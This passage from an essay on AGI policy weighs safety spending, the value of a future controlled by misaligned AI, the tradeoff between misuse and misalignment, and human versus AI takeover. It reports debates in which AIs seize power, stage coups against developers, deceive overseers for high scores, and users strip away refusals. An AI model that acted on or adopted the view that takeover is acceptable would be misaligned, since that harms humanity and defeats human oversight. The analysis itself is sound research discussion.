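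So the claim that selfish people should spend at least 1% of GDP a year doesn't hold at a risk of 1%, unless spending is much more effective than Jones assumes. It does hold at a risk of 5% or 10%, the median answers in the survey, although the researchers surveyed were not estimating the risk for a single decade. A little altruism also makes a large difference. If people value one future generation as large as the present one (as in the last row of the first table), the corrected optimum at a 1% risk rises from zero to 2.7% of GDP a year.

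### Taking the gamble and making it safer

An economist whose growth models can justify a 29% risk of extinction also wants a large safety budget. These positions are consistent, because making a gamble safer can be worthwhile even if the gamble is already worth taking.

The people with the most to gain from AGI also have the most to gain from reducing its risk. If a successful launch would give someone Bostrom's 1,400 years, removing one percentage point of the risk adds 14 years to their life expectancy. In Jones's model, increasing the value of life after AGI from $10 million to $15 million raises optimal spending on safety from 15.8% to 20.2% in his uncorrected figures.

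This argument applies to safety measures that cost money. If a measure instead delays AGI, larger benefits from AGI also increase what is lost with each year of waiting, which is why the pauses Bostrom finds best are often short.

### An ordinary government budget

Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's, using a method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They put the risk of such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85%, based on Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war). This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one over that decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

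They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. At least five-ninths of the world's population would die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if only those people are counted.

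These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut in risk, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. Also using the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate would make the benefits more than twenty times the costs.

Their aim is partly political. An argument from the trillions of people who might live in the future would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would reject a government that demanded such sacrifices. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what the added safety is worth to them. But this would not by itself justify funding refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because refuges would save hardly anyone now alive. Governments could still fund them if citizens wanted to help future generations, and $5 a year from each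 American would raise $1.65 billion. Measures that cost too much for each life saved would also fail the test, even if they made extinction less likely.

Shulman and Thornley believe these omissions matter little, because the best measures pass the test and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is plausible for pandemics, but less reassuring for AGI if cheap research doesn't work and only something very costly, such as a long delay, would greatly reduce the risk.

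Another limit is that a measure can be worthwhile for everyone together but not for whoever has to pay. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious assumptions, but a bargain for a coalition of countries. The problem is worse for individuals and companies. Jones describes the AI labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each expects the others to race whatever it does. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research.

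### How much safety a dollar buys

The two calculations differ most on how much spending would lower the risk, and neither estimate has much evidence behind it. Under Jones's main assumption, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure is 22 times as large and their preferred one more than 100 times, although their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. They defend the cautious figure by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, but this only restates the estimate more vividly and gives no independent reason to believe it.

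Part of the gap comes from the shape of Jones's formula. In it, the effect of another dollar falls by only half as spending rises from zero to a year's GDP, so the first billion dollars does hardly any more good than the hundredth billion. In practice, the first billion can go to the most promising projects, while a field with a few thousand researchers would struggle to use $300 billion a year well. The case for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending hundreds of billions.

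Only about $10 billion of Shulman and Thornley's package is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. On their cautious valuation, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years would have to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, to pay for itself, even valuing each life at Jones's $10 million and with no discounting.

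Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from a lab's customers to safety research while AGI is being developed. In his main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Almost anyone would accept that trade. But Gan assumes how productive safety research is, and says that his scenario rests on judgments of risk, not estimates of the actual probabilities. His figures are better evidence for when to spend than for how much, since safety knowledge gained early protects against every later danger.

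Current spending is small by any of these standards. The grant-makers in an online *ai safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though some amounts are guesses and a few grants may appear twice. Companies also fund their own safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety in one week of July 2026. The company calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% was typical, around $350 million of that went to safety, a rate of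 about $700 million a year.

Grants and Anthropic's computing come to about $2.5 billion a year. Governments and other companies add to this, but the total would have to be more than twenty times that $2.5 billion to reach the corrected lower bound of $56 billion. Some proposals would considerably raise the share of resources that companies devote to safety. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Gan also notes that a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

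Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected numbers still support his view if the risk is several per cent, or if the next few billion dollars are much more effective than his model assumes. Another $10 billion a year for a decade would be worth it to Americans now alive if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 33,000.

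## The view that a future run by misaligned AI could still be valuable

Most models of growth, timing and safety spending value a failed launch at zero, because they assume nobody survives it. But an AGI that killed everyone to gain control would still exist afterwards, and it might build a civilisation of its own. If AI minds can have good lives, V_M should include those lives.

In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Matthew Barnett lists this view among his disagreements with most effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He developed the argument in forum posts in 2024 and 2025.

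### Replacement instead of an empty world

An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation on Earth, and nothing would take its place. Barnett argues that an AI takeover would instead replace humans as civilisation's rulers. The stars might still support enormous numbers of minds, as in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, but those minds would not be human or under human control. A total utilitarian counts welfare wherever it occurs and so cannot assume that this future is worthless.

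Barnett objects that the usual long-term case for delaying AGI assumes, without showing it, that an AI takeover would be as bad as an asteroid that wiped out humanity. He thinks this assumption usually rests on a preference for the human species as such, which he considers a prejudice similar to disregarding animals because they are not human.

In 2024 he set out how alignment work and delay look from three moral perspectives.

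| What matters | Alignment work | Delaying AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare over the long run | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear |
| Survival of the human species for its own sake | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AGI poses a non-negligible risk to the species |
| People alive now or in the near future | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

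Barnett rejects the perspective in the middle row and is sympathetic to the other two. He therefore supports alignment work, mainly because it would help people alive today, but opposes a long pause.

The one-in-three figure comes from Jones's model with log utility. With γ at 2, Jones's cutoff comes close to one in three only if AI also halves the death rate, so Barnett's last row depends heavily on AGI lengthening lives. Barnett answers that anyone who doubts AI could do this should also doubt that it could kill everyone, since both would take a very powerful system. That is partly right, but killing people may be much easier than curing ageing.

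Barnett concedes that a takeover that killed everyone would be a terrible disaster for the people killed. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay on the grounds that AIs might lack consciousness or create immense suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay rarely give evidence for either claim. He grants that a short pause that made AGI much safer could also benefit people alive today, though he doubts that a pause would achieve this.

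He is less convincing when he says that everyone's death in a takeover would not be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades. Using Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years per person, a takeover that killed all 8 billion people would take away about 320 billion years of life. The two look similarly bad only if aligned AGI would have let people live for many centuries, because then someone who dies of old age also loses most of the life they could have had.

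Barnett also uses a thought experiment to argue that most people care little about the species. In one scenario, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, after which a new set of biological humans takes over. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but the scenarios also differ by 98 years of life and much misery. The example shows that there is a limit to what people would sacrifice to preserve humanity, but they could still be willing to sacrifice a lot.

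### Christiano's question about successors

Paul Christiano asked a similar question in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He separates two properties that are easy to confuse: mattering morally in one's own right, for instance because one can suffer, and having preferences that would be good to satisfy. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter more in the long run, because they determine what it does with everything it controls. Whether or not it is conscious, an AI could fill a galaxy with happy lives or with something worthless.

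Some people feel that humanity should be glad for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects they are thinking of AIs as children. He says it would be just as accurate to think of AIs as corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, maximising something like profit. He doesn't think either comparison settles anything. He called the question of which AIs would be good successors possibly the most important in moral philosophy at the time.

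Christiano's example of a good successor is deliberately implausible. In it, someone simulates the Earth and reruns evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then shows its members the real world and hands over control. Nobody has trained these beings to do what humans want, so they are not aligned in his sense. But they evolved much as we did, and many people might rather hand over to them than accept a sizeable risk of extinction.

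Part of Christiano's reason is that other civilisations may face the same choice, and all of them could do better if each were willing to hand over control to a civilisation that would have done the same in its place. He therefore suggests testing whether the simulated beings are generous in this way before giving them anything. One commenter replied that predicting the decisions of an alien society might be as hard as alignment. Christiano thought it would be feasible for anyone able to rerun evolution, because they could watch the society under many conditions.

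*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, an essay about Christiano's post, makes clear that he would still rather build aligned AI. If humans keep control, they can hand it over later if they find a good successor, but they can't get it back once they lose it.

This option can have value even if a misaligned future is as good as an aligned one on average. Suppose V_A is 100 and V_M is equally likely to be 50 or 150, depending on facts about AI minds that nobody knows yet. Both average 100. But if humans stay in control, learn the value of V_M, and hand over whenever the AI future is better, they get 100 half the time and 150 the other half, for an average of 125. If they have only a 10% chance of handing over after learning that they should, the average is 102.5.

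Barnett doubts that this option is worth much. He says the present generation will soon be gone anyway, and that trusting whoever comes next to choose well already assumes that human values are special. This is a fair objection to expecting the full 25 units, but even a small chance of a wise handover has some value. He also points out that people die while we wait, which is a reason against delay but not against aligning AGI.

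### Value on purpose or as a by-product

In his 2024 post, Barnett predicted that people with aligned AGI would mostly use it to enrich themselves and their families. Whether the AIs doing the work were conscious would then depend on which kind was cheaper to build. The same economic pressures would apply in a civilisation run by misaligned AI, so he saw little reason to expect the two futures to differ in how many happy minds they contained.

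Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that this overlooks deliberate efforts to create value, which he expects to produce nearly all of it even if only a minority of people make them. Some people will want to use their resources to create as much value as they can, and they will have a long time to work out how, with advice from minds much smarter than theirs. A computer running the best lives anyone can design might produce far more value than one running a factory whose control system happens to be conscious.

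The size of that difference matters a lot. Suppose that under human control, 10% of resources go to creating value on purpose, and each percent of the other 90% produces 1 unit of value as a by-product. The table shows the value of a misaligned future as a percentage of the value of an aligned one, for different guesses about how productive deliberate effort is and how much of it the AIs would make.

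| Value of deliberate effort compared with by-products | AIs devote nothing to it | AIs devote 1% | AIs devote 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91% | 92% | 109% |
| 10 times | 53% | 57% | 147% |
| 100 times | 9% | 18% | 191% |

If deliberate effort is only twice as productive, V_M is close to V_A whatever the AIs want. If it is a hundred times as productive, V_M depends almost entirely on whether the AIs want to create value and have roughly the right idea of what it is. Greenblatt thinks having the right idea is also a demanding condition. He says that even if two agents both try to maximise good experiences, one could easily think the other's results a hundred times less valuable for the same amount of computation.

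He also explains how a minority could have such a large effect. If 90% of people mainly want status, they may compete for fine land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, which need little computing power. The 10% who want to create good lives could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. Barnett's prediction that most people will be selfish therefore lowers V_A less than it first appears to.

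Barnett answers that Greenblatt undervalues ordinary consumption. If an AI uses its resources to make itself extremely happy, a utilitarian should count that happiness as much as happiness created out of altruism. Greenblatt accepts this but doubts that selfish agents would create many minds. Ten billion rich humans, for example, are far fewer than the same resources could support. Barnett uses the same point to argue that a huge population of misaligned AIs with modest incomes might contain more total welfare than a small population of very rich humans. But this would require AIs that want either to multiply or to have good experiences, and Greenblatt expects current training methods to produce AIs that care about bringing about certain outcomes instead.

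Greenblatt adds that if Barnett is right that selfish humans would waste most of the future and misaligned AIs would do about as badly, the best plan would instead be to persuade humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully designed successor. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a deal of this sort, in which nearby space is used according to present human values and distant space goes to AIs that pursue the good.

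### Whether AIs would want similar things

Another commenter argued that a total utilitarian who knows nothing else about AIs should expect more from humans than from AIs. The argument treats human values and AI values as two random selections from a million possible value systems that people could express in familiar moral concepts. We already know that the human selection includes total utilitarianism, because some humans hold it, but the AI selection might not include it.

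Barnett also notes that developers train AIs on human writing and then shape them to be helpful and kind. He expects the AIs to pick up human moral concepts and perhaps to lack some human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the wish to leave wild nature alone even if it contains a lot of suffering. They might also want more offspring than humans do. The commenter replied that it was equally plausible that AIs would lack the human intuitions that support utilitarianism and want fewer offspring. The commenter also thought that some people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and doubted that AIs would share those features. Barnett agreed that there were weak reasons of this kind, but no strong ones, to expect humans to be more utilitarian than AIs.

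Some of this disagreement is about what "unaligned" means. Barnett means the AI that companies would build if specialist alignment research stopped. Engineers would still train it on human feedback, so it would probably behave well in most ways. The commenter thought an AI like that might count as fairly successful alignment. But V_M stands for the outcome when alignment fails, including the worst case in which AI takes control. A takeover would be evidence about the AI's goals.

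Suppose ordinary training produces decent values 80% of the time and ruthless ones 20% of the time. If 5% of the decent AIs and 50% of the ruthless ones would seize power, ruthless AIs would carry out 71% of takeovers, so a takeover would be evidence that the AI was ruthless. Greenblatt makes this point in the thread under Barnett's question. Barnett replies that it isn't strong evidence, partly because people use "takeover" for so many different things. His reply works for a gradual and lawful shift of influence to AIs, which he thinks likely even if alignment succeeds, but much less well for a coup against the AI's own developers, which is what Greenblatt has in mind.

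Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks the default outcome would be much worse than human control even for someone with no attachment to humanity. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he judges outcomes from a cosmopolitan point of view that welcomes strange and diverse minds, but still expects the AI that humanity is likely to build to produce a drastically worse future than a random alien species would. He finds it plausible that the aliens would do drastically worse than unaided humans, and thinks a friendly superintelligence would do far better than any of them.

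Soares argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that someone who hopes for a future full of strange and happy beings has a reason to work on alignment, because concern for others is a particular feature of a mind that intelligence alone does not produce. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. For example, early humans needed to trade favours, lived among relatives, and used empathy to predict one another. He thinks a different history would probably not have led to the same result.

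Christiano disagreed in the discussion under Soares's post. He said that humans usually care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and that there is no good argument that AIs would care so little that they would kill everyone to use their atoms. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Soares doubted that humans are kind in quite this way. He said that if he spent $5 on fish, he would rather help them become wiser than give them what they now want. Christiano thought most people would consult the creatures they were trying to help and notice if those creatures did not want to die. Another participant worried that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, and said that death might then be preferable.

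Whether a misaligned AI would be slightly kind matters a great deal to people alive today, because a trillionth of the universe's resources would be enough to keep them alive and comfortable. On the total view, slight kindness makes almost no difference to V_M, which depends on what the AI does with the rest of the resources. The future could therefore lose nearly all its value even if Christiano is right about the kindness.

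Barnett also responds to worries about alien values by arguing that each human generation already dies and leaves the world to people who never agreed to keep its values, and few people call that a catastrophe. Forethought likewise argues that strange values are not a drawback specific to AI, because human values will also change dramatically over long periods.

Critics replied that children share their parents' genes and culture and so keep a large part of their values. The comparison is strongest for the very distant future, when our descendants may have little in common with us. But those descendants would have reached their values through many small steps, and people who cared about the outcome could argue and correct mistakes at each one. An AI takeover could instead impose whatever values one company's training happened to produce. This difference matters to people who think that careful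 reflection improves values. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially towards views like his own, while Barnett suspects that such hopes rest more on wishful thinking than on evidence about human behaviour.

The charge of prejudice in favour of humans also doesn't fit Greenblatt very well. He expects 50–90% of the value of human control if aliens took over the universe, and 10–30% if AIs did. In his ideal future, literal humans would use only a tiny share of all resources. Barnett finds it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs that have learned from human writing. Greenblatt replies that aliens would be in a position similar to ours, whereas developers may select AIs intensively for getting high scores, including by deceiving their overseers.

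### Consciousness

V_M could be zero on versions of utilitarianism that value only experience, because there might be nobody to experience the future. Barnett thinks this is unlikely. Octopuses are probably conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness can evolve more than once. Most leading theories also explain consciousness through information processing that a computer could carry out. Barnett adds that an AI might not need to be conscious for its future to have value on a version of utilitarianism that values satisfied preferences.

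The commenter who offered the million value systems agreed that AIs might feel pleasure and pain but was less confident. The commenter argued that an animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pain may be useful for that. Developers usually train an AI with a separate procedure that adjusts it after it has acted, and the AI never receives the training score as something it could feel. The commenter gave an explanation like this perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and called the number made up.

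If AIs had only a 70% chance of being conscious, V_M would fall to 70% of what it would otherwise be, unless conscious AIs created enough extra value to compensate. Barnett suggests they could, because AIs might be more conscious than humans or have more welfare per unit of matter. To offset the 30% chance of no value, a misaligned future would have to be worth 143 instead of 100 if its minds were conscious. A value that high is possible, but the possibility alone is no reason to expect it.

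The reason the AIs might lack consciousness also matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no computer can ever be conscious. If none can, the aligned future also loses nearly all its value, because nearly all the minds it could support are simulated. Both averages therefore fall by about 30%, and V_M stays at nearly the same percentage of V_A. Suppose instead that some computers can be conscious, but there is a 30% chance that a misaligned AI would not build that kind. Humans who cared about experience could still build conscious minds, so V_A stays at 100 and only V_M falls. Doubts about whether a misaligned AI would build conscious minds therefore strengthen the case against it more than general doubts about machine consciousness do.

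AI welfare also affects the value of an aligned future. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if humans create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. So discovering that AIs have welfare would tend to raise V_M, but it might also lower V_A if the aligned future depended on mistreated AIs.

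### How much the value of a misaligned future matters

When Greenblatt pressed him for numbers in December 2023, Barnett ranked four outcomes by how good he would consider them.

| Outcome | Now | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100 | 50 |
| Unaligned AI | 15 | 25 |

Barnett's estimate of the value of aligned AI falls by half over the century because he cares about people now alive and their communities, and most of these will be gone by then. This is presumably also why he thinks unaligned AI would be less bad later. He said he had not thought much about the exact figures. The figures reflect his overall moral view, which gives great weight to people now alive, so they are compatible with his claim that alignment might be neutral for a total utilitarian.

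His figure of 15 is within Greenblatt's range of 10 to 30. After a long argument, Greenblatt wondered whether their disagreements about the value of unaligned AI were only minor and quantitative. They still disagree about how bad delay would be.

By Barnett's numbers, building AGI now is worth 100 − 85p, where p is the current risk that it is misaligned. A hundred-year delay that removed all risk would be worth 50, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 59%. Barnett is a prominent opponent of pausing, but these numbers could justify a shorter delay. If the values change steadily over the century, after ten years aligned AI is worth 95 and unaligned AI 16. Starting from a risk of 20%, a ten-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 15%, which takes a moderate rate of safety progress, just under 3% a year.

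The next table shows the results under an impersonal view for V_M = 15 and V_M = 90, with V_A at 100. The last two rows use Binder's model with a background risk of 0.1% a year and an AGI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| | V_M = 0 | V_M = 15 | V_M = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of cutting p from 20% to 15% | 5 units | 4.25 units | 0.5 units |
| Delay worth accepting for a one-point cut, on Bostrom's reasoning | 10 million years | 8.5 million years | 1 million years |
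| Risk at which to launch | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Best wait | 30 years | 28 years | 7 years |

A V_M of 15 changes almost nothing, and on Bostrom's reasoning even 90 would justify a very long delay. V_M matters much more when there is background risk. An asteroid or a plague would leave nothing of value, so at V_M = 90 one percentage point of ordinary extinction risk is as bad as ten points of misalignment risk, and launching earlier is better. In the same thread, Barnett suggested that people concerned with the long run should go ahead at a total risk of about 10%, but added that how much a delay would reduce the risk matters more. The 10% figure is close to the 9.9% in the table, so his suggestion would make sense in Binder's model if a misaligned future were worth about 90% of an aligned one.

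Barnett's challenge to the long-term argument therefore works only if V_M is, on average, very close to V_A or higher. It isn't enough that AI minds can have good lives. He says that either future could be better and that we should suspend judgement until there is better evidence. But anyone deciding whether to delay has to estimate the average difference, and uncertainty makes that difference zero only if the possible gains and losses balance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the two futures are equally valuable and a 50% chance that the misaligned one is worth 10% as much. Then V_M is 55 if V_A is 100, and cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth 2.25 units, almost half of what it is worth when V_M is zero.

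### Evidence that would change the estimate

Some of the evidence concerns what AIs want. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* takes GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour as a sign that alignment generalises well. Barnett acknowledges that the model might only be predicting human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible. However, GPT-4 mainly answered questions and had little opportunity to gain power, so its behaviour is weak evidence about systems that could take control, and even weaker evidence about those that would.

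Researchers could learn more by giving AI agents large resources in realistic simulations and observing how they use them when they no longer need human approval. If an agent still used some of its resources to help others, and did not realise it was in a test, that would support Barnett's view. It would also help to know whether models from different companies converge on similar goals after long reflection, and whether thoughtful humans find those goals attractive. Evidence that training for high scores reduces the kindness a model learned from human writing would support Greenblatt and Soares.

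The most useful thing to learn about consciousness would be whether it makes an AI more capable or more efficient. If it does, even an AI indifferent to experience would probably create a lot of it, though it would have no particular reason to make that experience pleasant. If an AI works just as well without consciousness, V_M depends much more on whether the AI wants conscious minds to exist.

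## The view that alignment alone does not make the outcome good

Barnett doubts the usual case for alignment because a misaligned future might be better than people assume, while other writers think an aligned future might be worse. Alignment gets AGI to do what some people want, and those people might use it to seize power or to cause suffering on a scale impossible without it. Even well-meaning people might waste most of the future's potential.

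This affects the test for a policy, which multiplies the cut in p by (V_A − V_M). The test assumes that alignment work lowers p while V_A and V_M stay fixed, but the methods that make an AI takeover less likely may also change what an aligned future is like or how bad a failure is.

### Obedient AGI and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* describes a dilemma in which alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but misuse easier. Alignment makes misuse easier because an AGI with its own goals would eventually stop following a would-be dictator's plan. An AGI able to overpower humanity for its own ends could also do so on someone's orders, so anyone who fears a takeover should also fear the people who control such a system.

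Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that alignment makes misuse more likely by definition. An AGI is always aligned with some group, and the danger is to those outside it, so the danger would disappear if the group included every being that matters morally. Alignment also comes in degrees. One level might be enough to prevent a takeover but too low for a tyrant's long and complicated plans. At another level, the AGI might be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic task but not enough to stay under control. Whether alignment work makes misuse more likely therefore depends on the methods, and they consider several.

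| Method | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People compare a model's answers, and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer | Worse: whoever runs the training chooses what to reward |
| Constitutional AI | Another AI does the comparing | Worse, for the same reason |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter patterns inside the model to make it more honest or helpful, for example | Worse: the same technique can make it less honest |
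| Corrigibility | The AI lets people correct its goals | Worse: people can also give it bad ones |
| Robustness | The AI behaves the same way when inputs are strange or hostile | Better: it is harder to trick |
| AI control | Safeguards work even if the AI tries to get round them | Probably better, especially if they track who uses the AI for what |
| Governance | Governments slow races, require outside risk assessments and make companies liable for harm | Better, and it also lowers takeover risk |

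Feedback training usually also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, which should limit misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that users keep finding ways around the refusals, and that a small amount of further training can remove them. They add that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes harmful systems easier to train. A company's staff can retrain its models however they like, and a government could force the staff to retrain them.

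An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, since it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. But few customers want an assistant that resists them, and people worried about misalignment fear an AGI that refuses to let anyone change its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether stable goals could reduce misuse without adding too much takeover risk.

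They don't estimate the size of the tradeoff, but a simple example shows how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of better alignment. Suppose 20% of futures with AGI are misaligned and 10% of the aligned ones end in catastrophic misuse. If both kinds of catastrophe have a value of 0 and every other future has a value of 100, the expected value of AGI is 72. An alignment method that lowers the misalignment risk to 15% raises the expected value to 76.5 if misuse stays at 10%, but the gain disappears if the method also raises misuse to 15.3%. So with these numbers, the method stops being worth using only if it adds about as many percentage points of misuse risk as it removes of misalignment risk. Halving the original misuse risk by other means, such as governance, would raise the expected value from 72 to 76, almost as much as the five-point cut in misalignment.

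A tradeoff that bad seems unlikely for most safety research. Companies have to make AI follow instructions to sell it, so much of the misuse risk would exist even if nobody worked on alignment for safety reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also conclude that alignment methods may still be worth using, even if they inevitably increase misuse. Their argument is a stronger reason to also work on robustness and governance, which reduce one danger without increasing the other.

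### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

That calculation gives both catastrophes the same value. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by a human with AGI would be worse than one by the AI. He calls the piece a rough research note and is not confident in the conclusion.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from selfish acts that nobody notices. Developers, by contrast, work hard to reward AI for kindness and honesty, and they can monitor its behaviour, and even its thinking, much more closely than society monitors any person. Davidson judged the models of early 2025 to be nicer, more patient and less selfish than people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader noted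 that AI models have nothing to gain or lose when researchers test their generosity, so they may look better than they would if they faced human temptations.

The average AI and the average human don't take over the world. Greenblatt's point that a takeover is evidence of bad values applies to humans too, but Davidson thinks it counts more heavily against AIs because their values are more uncertain. One could illustrate this by scoring values on a scale where 100 is ideal, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve and only those below 10 lead to a takeover.

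| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average among those who take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs | 60 | 40 | −9 |
| Humans, if they are fairly alike | 40 | 15 | 4 |
| Humans, if they vary as much as AIs | 40 | 40 | −13 |

AIs are better than humans on average in every row. The AIs that take over are nonetheless worse than human usurpers if humans are fairly alike, but better if humans vary as much as AIs do. Davidson thinks humans vary a lot, and that the people most likely to seize power are self-obsessed and callous. They might also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. However, a dictator with limitless wealth and no rivals would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.

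Davidson also thinks the cutoff in this picture is slightly misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect laws and other people's rights. An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept limits, though they might still have given it good values. If 20% of AIs have bad values, and bad values are unrelated to whether an AI accepts limits, then 80% of the AIs that take over will have good values. If the two failures always occur together, none will. He expects some connection, and regards an AI takeover as moderate evidence of bad values.

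Davidson acknowledges the main weakness of his case, which is that it extrapolates from models whose training concentrated on being helpful and harmless. Developers may train later systems mostly on automated tasks such as writing software, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. Davidson thinks such an AI might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value. Readers on LessWrong were less optimistic. One argued that if this kind of training makes alignment harder, it makes takeovers more likely and the AIs that carry them out worse.

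Another reader objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because even cruel people want things from others, such as love or fear, and so have a reason to keep some alive. Someone replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, while a Hitler with AGI could replace nearly everyone with AIs he preferred. The objector still thought survival under such a ruler far better than extinction, because the regime might one day end. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than it used to be, because AGI might keep a dictator alive and in power for a very long time.

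Davidson's conclusion is a minority view even among people who worry about human takeover. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which problems to work on, lists AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems in its guide *Extreme power concentration*, but ranks AI takeover first.

Even if Davidson is right, alignment could be very valuable, because human takeover is only one of its possible outcomes. Suppose an AI takeover is worth 15, which was Barnett's figure for unaligned AI, a human takeover is worth 5, and any other aligned future is worth 100. If a quarter of aligned futures end in human takeover, V_A is about 76, and the gain from alignment (V_A − V_M) falls from 85 to 61. The gain disappears only if human takeover happens in 89% of aligned futures, or in 57% if human takeover is worth −50. His argument is therefore a good reason to guard against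 coups, but it is a reason to give up on alignment only if a coup is very likely.

However, 100 may be too high a value for an aligned future without a human takeover. One reader was not confident that the future would be good even if the US government, rather than a lone dictator, controlled the world through AGI. If that value were only 20 and the other two stayed the same, alignment would become worthless once a third of aligned futures ended in human takeover.

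### How much of the possible value humanity would capture

William MacAskill argues that a future can seem wonderful by present standards and still be a small fraction as good as it could have been. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) models the expected value of the future as Survival multiplied by Flourishing. Survival is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar disasters this century, which he puts at about 80%. Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity avoids them, as a percentage of the best feasible future, and he puts it at about 10%.

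| | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's rough estimate | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Catastrophe ruled out | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Best feasible future if humanity survives | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Perfecting the future would gain 72 points, 36 times the 2 points gained by ruling out catastrophe. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

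The low figure for flourishing is based on the view that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the available value, and that people are unlikely to aim for it. The second claim is needed because people can reach a narrow target by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. MacAskill therefore has to show that people with power will either not work out what is good or not care enough to pursue it, and that they will not make good enough deals with those who do pursue it.

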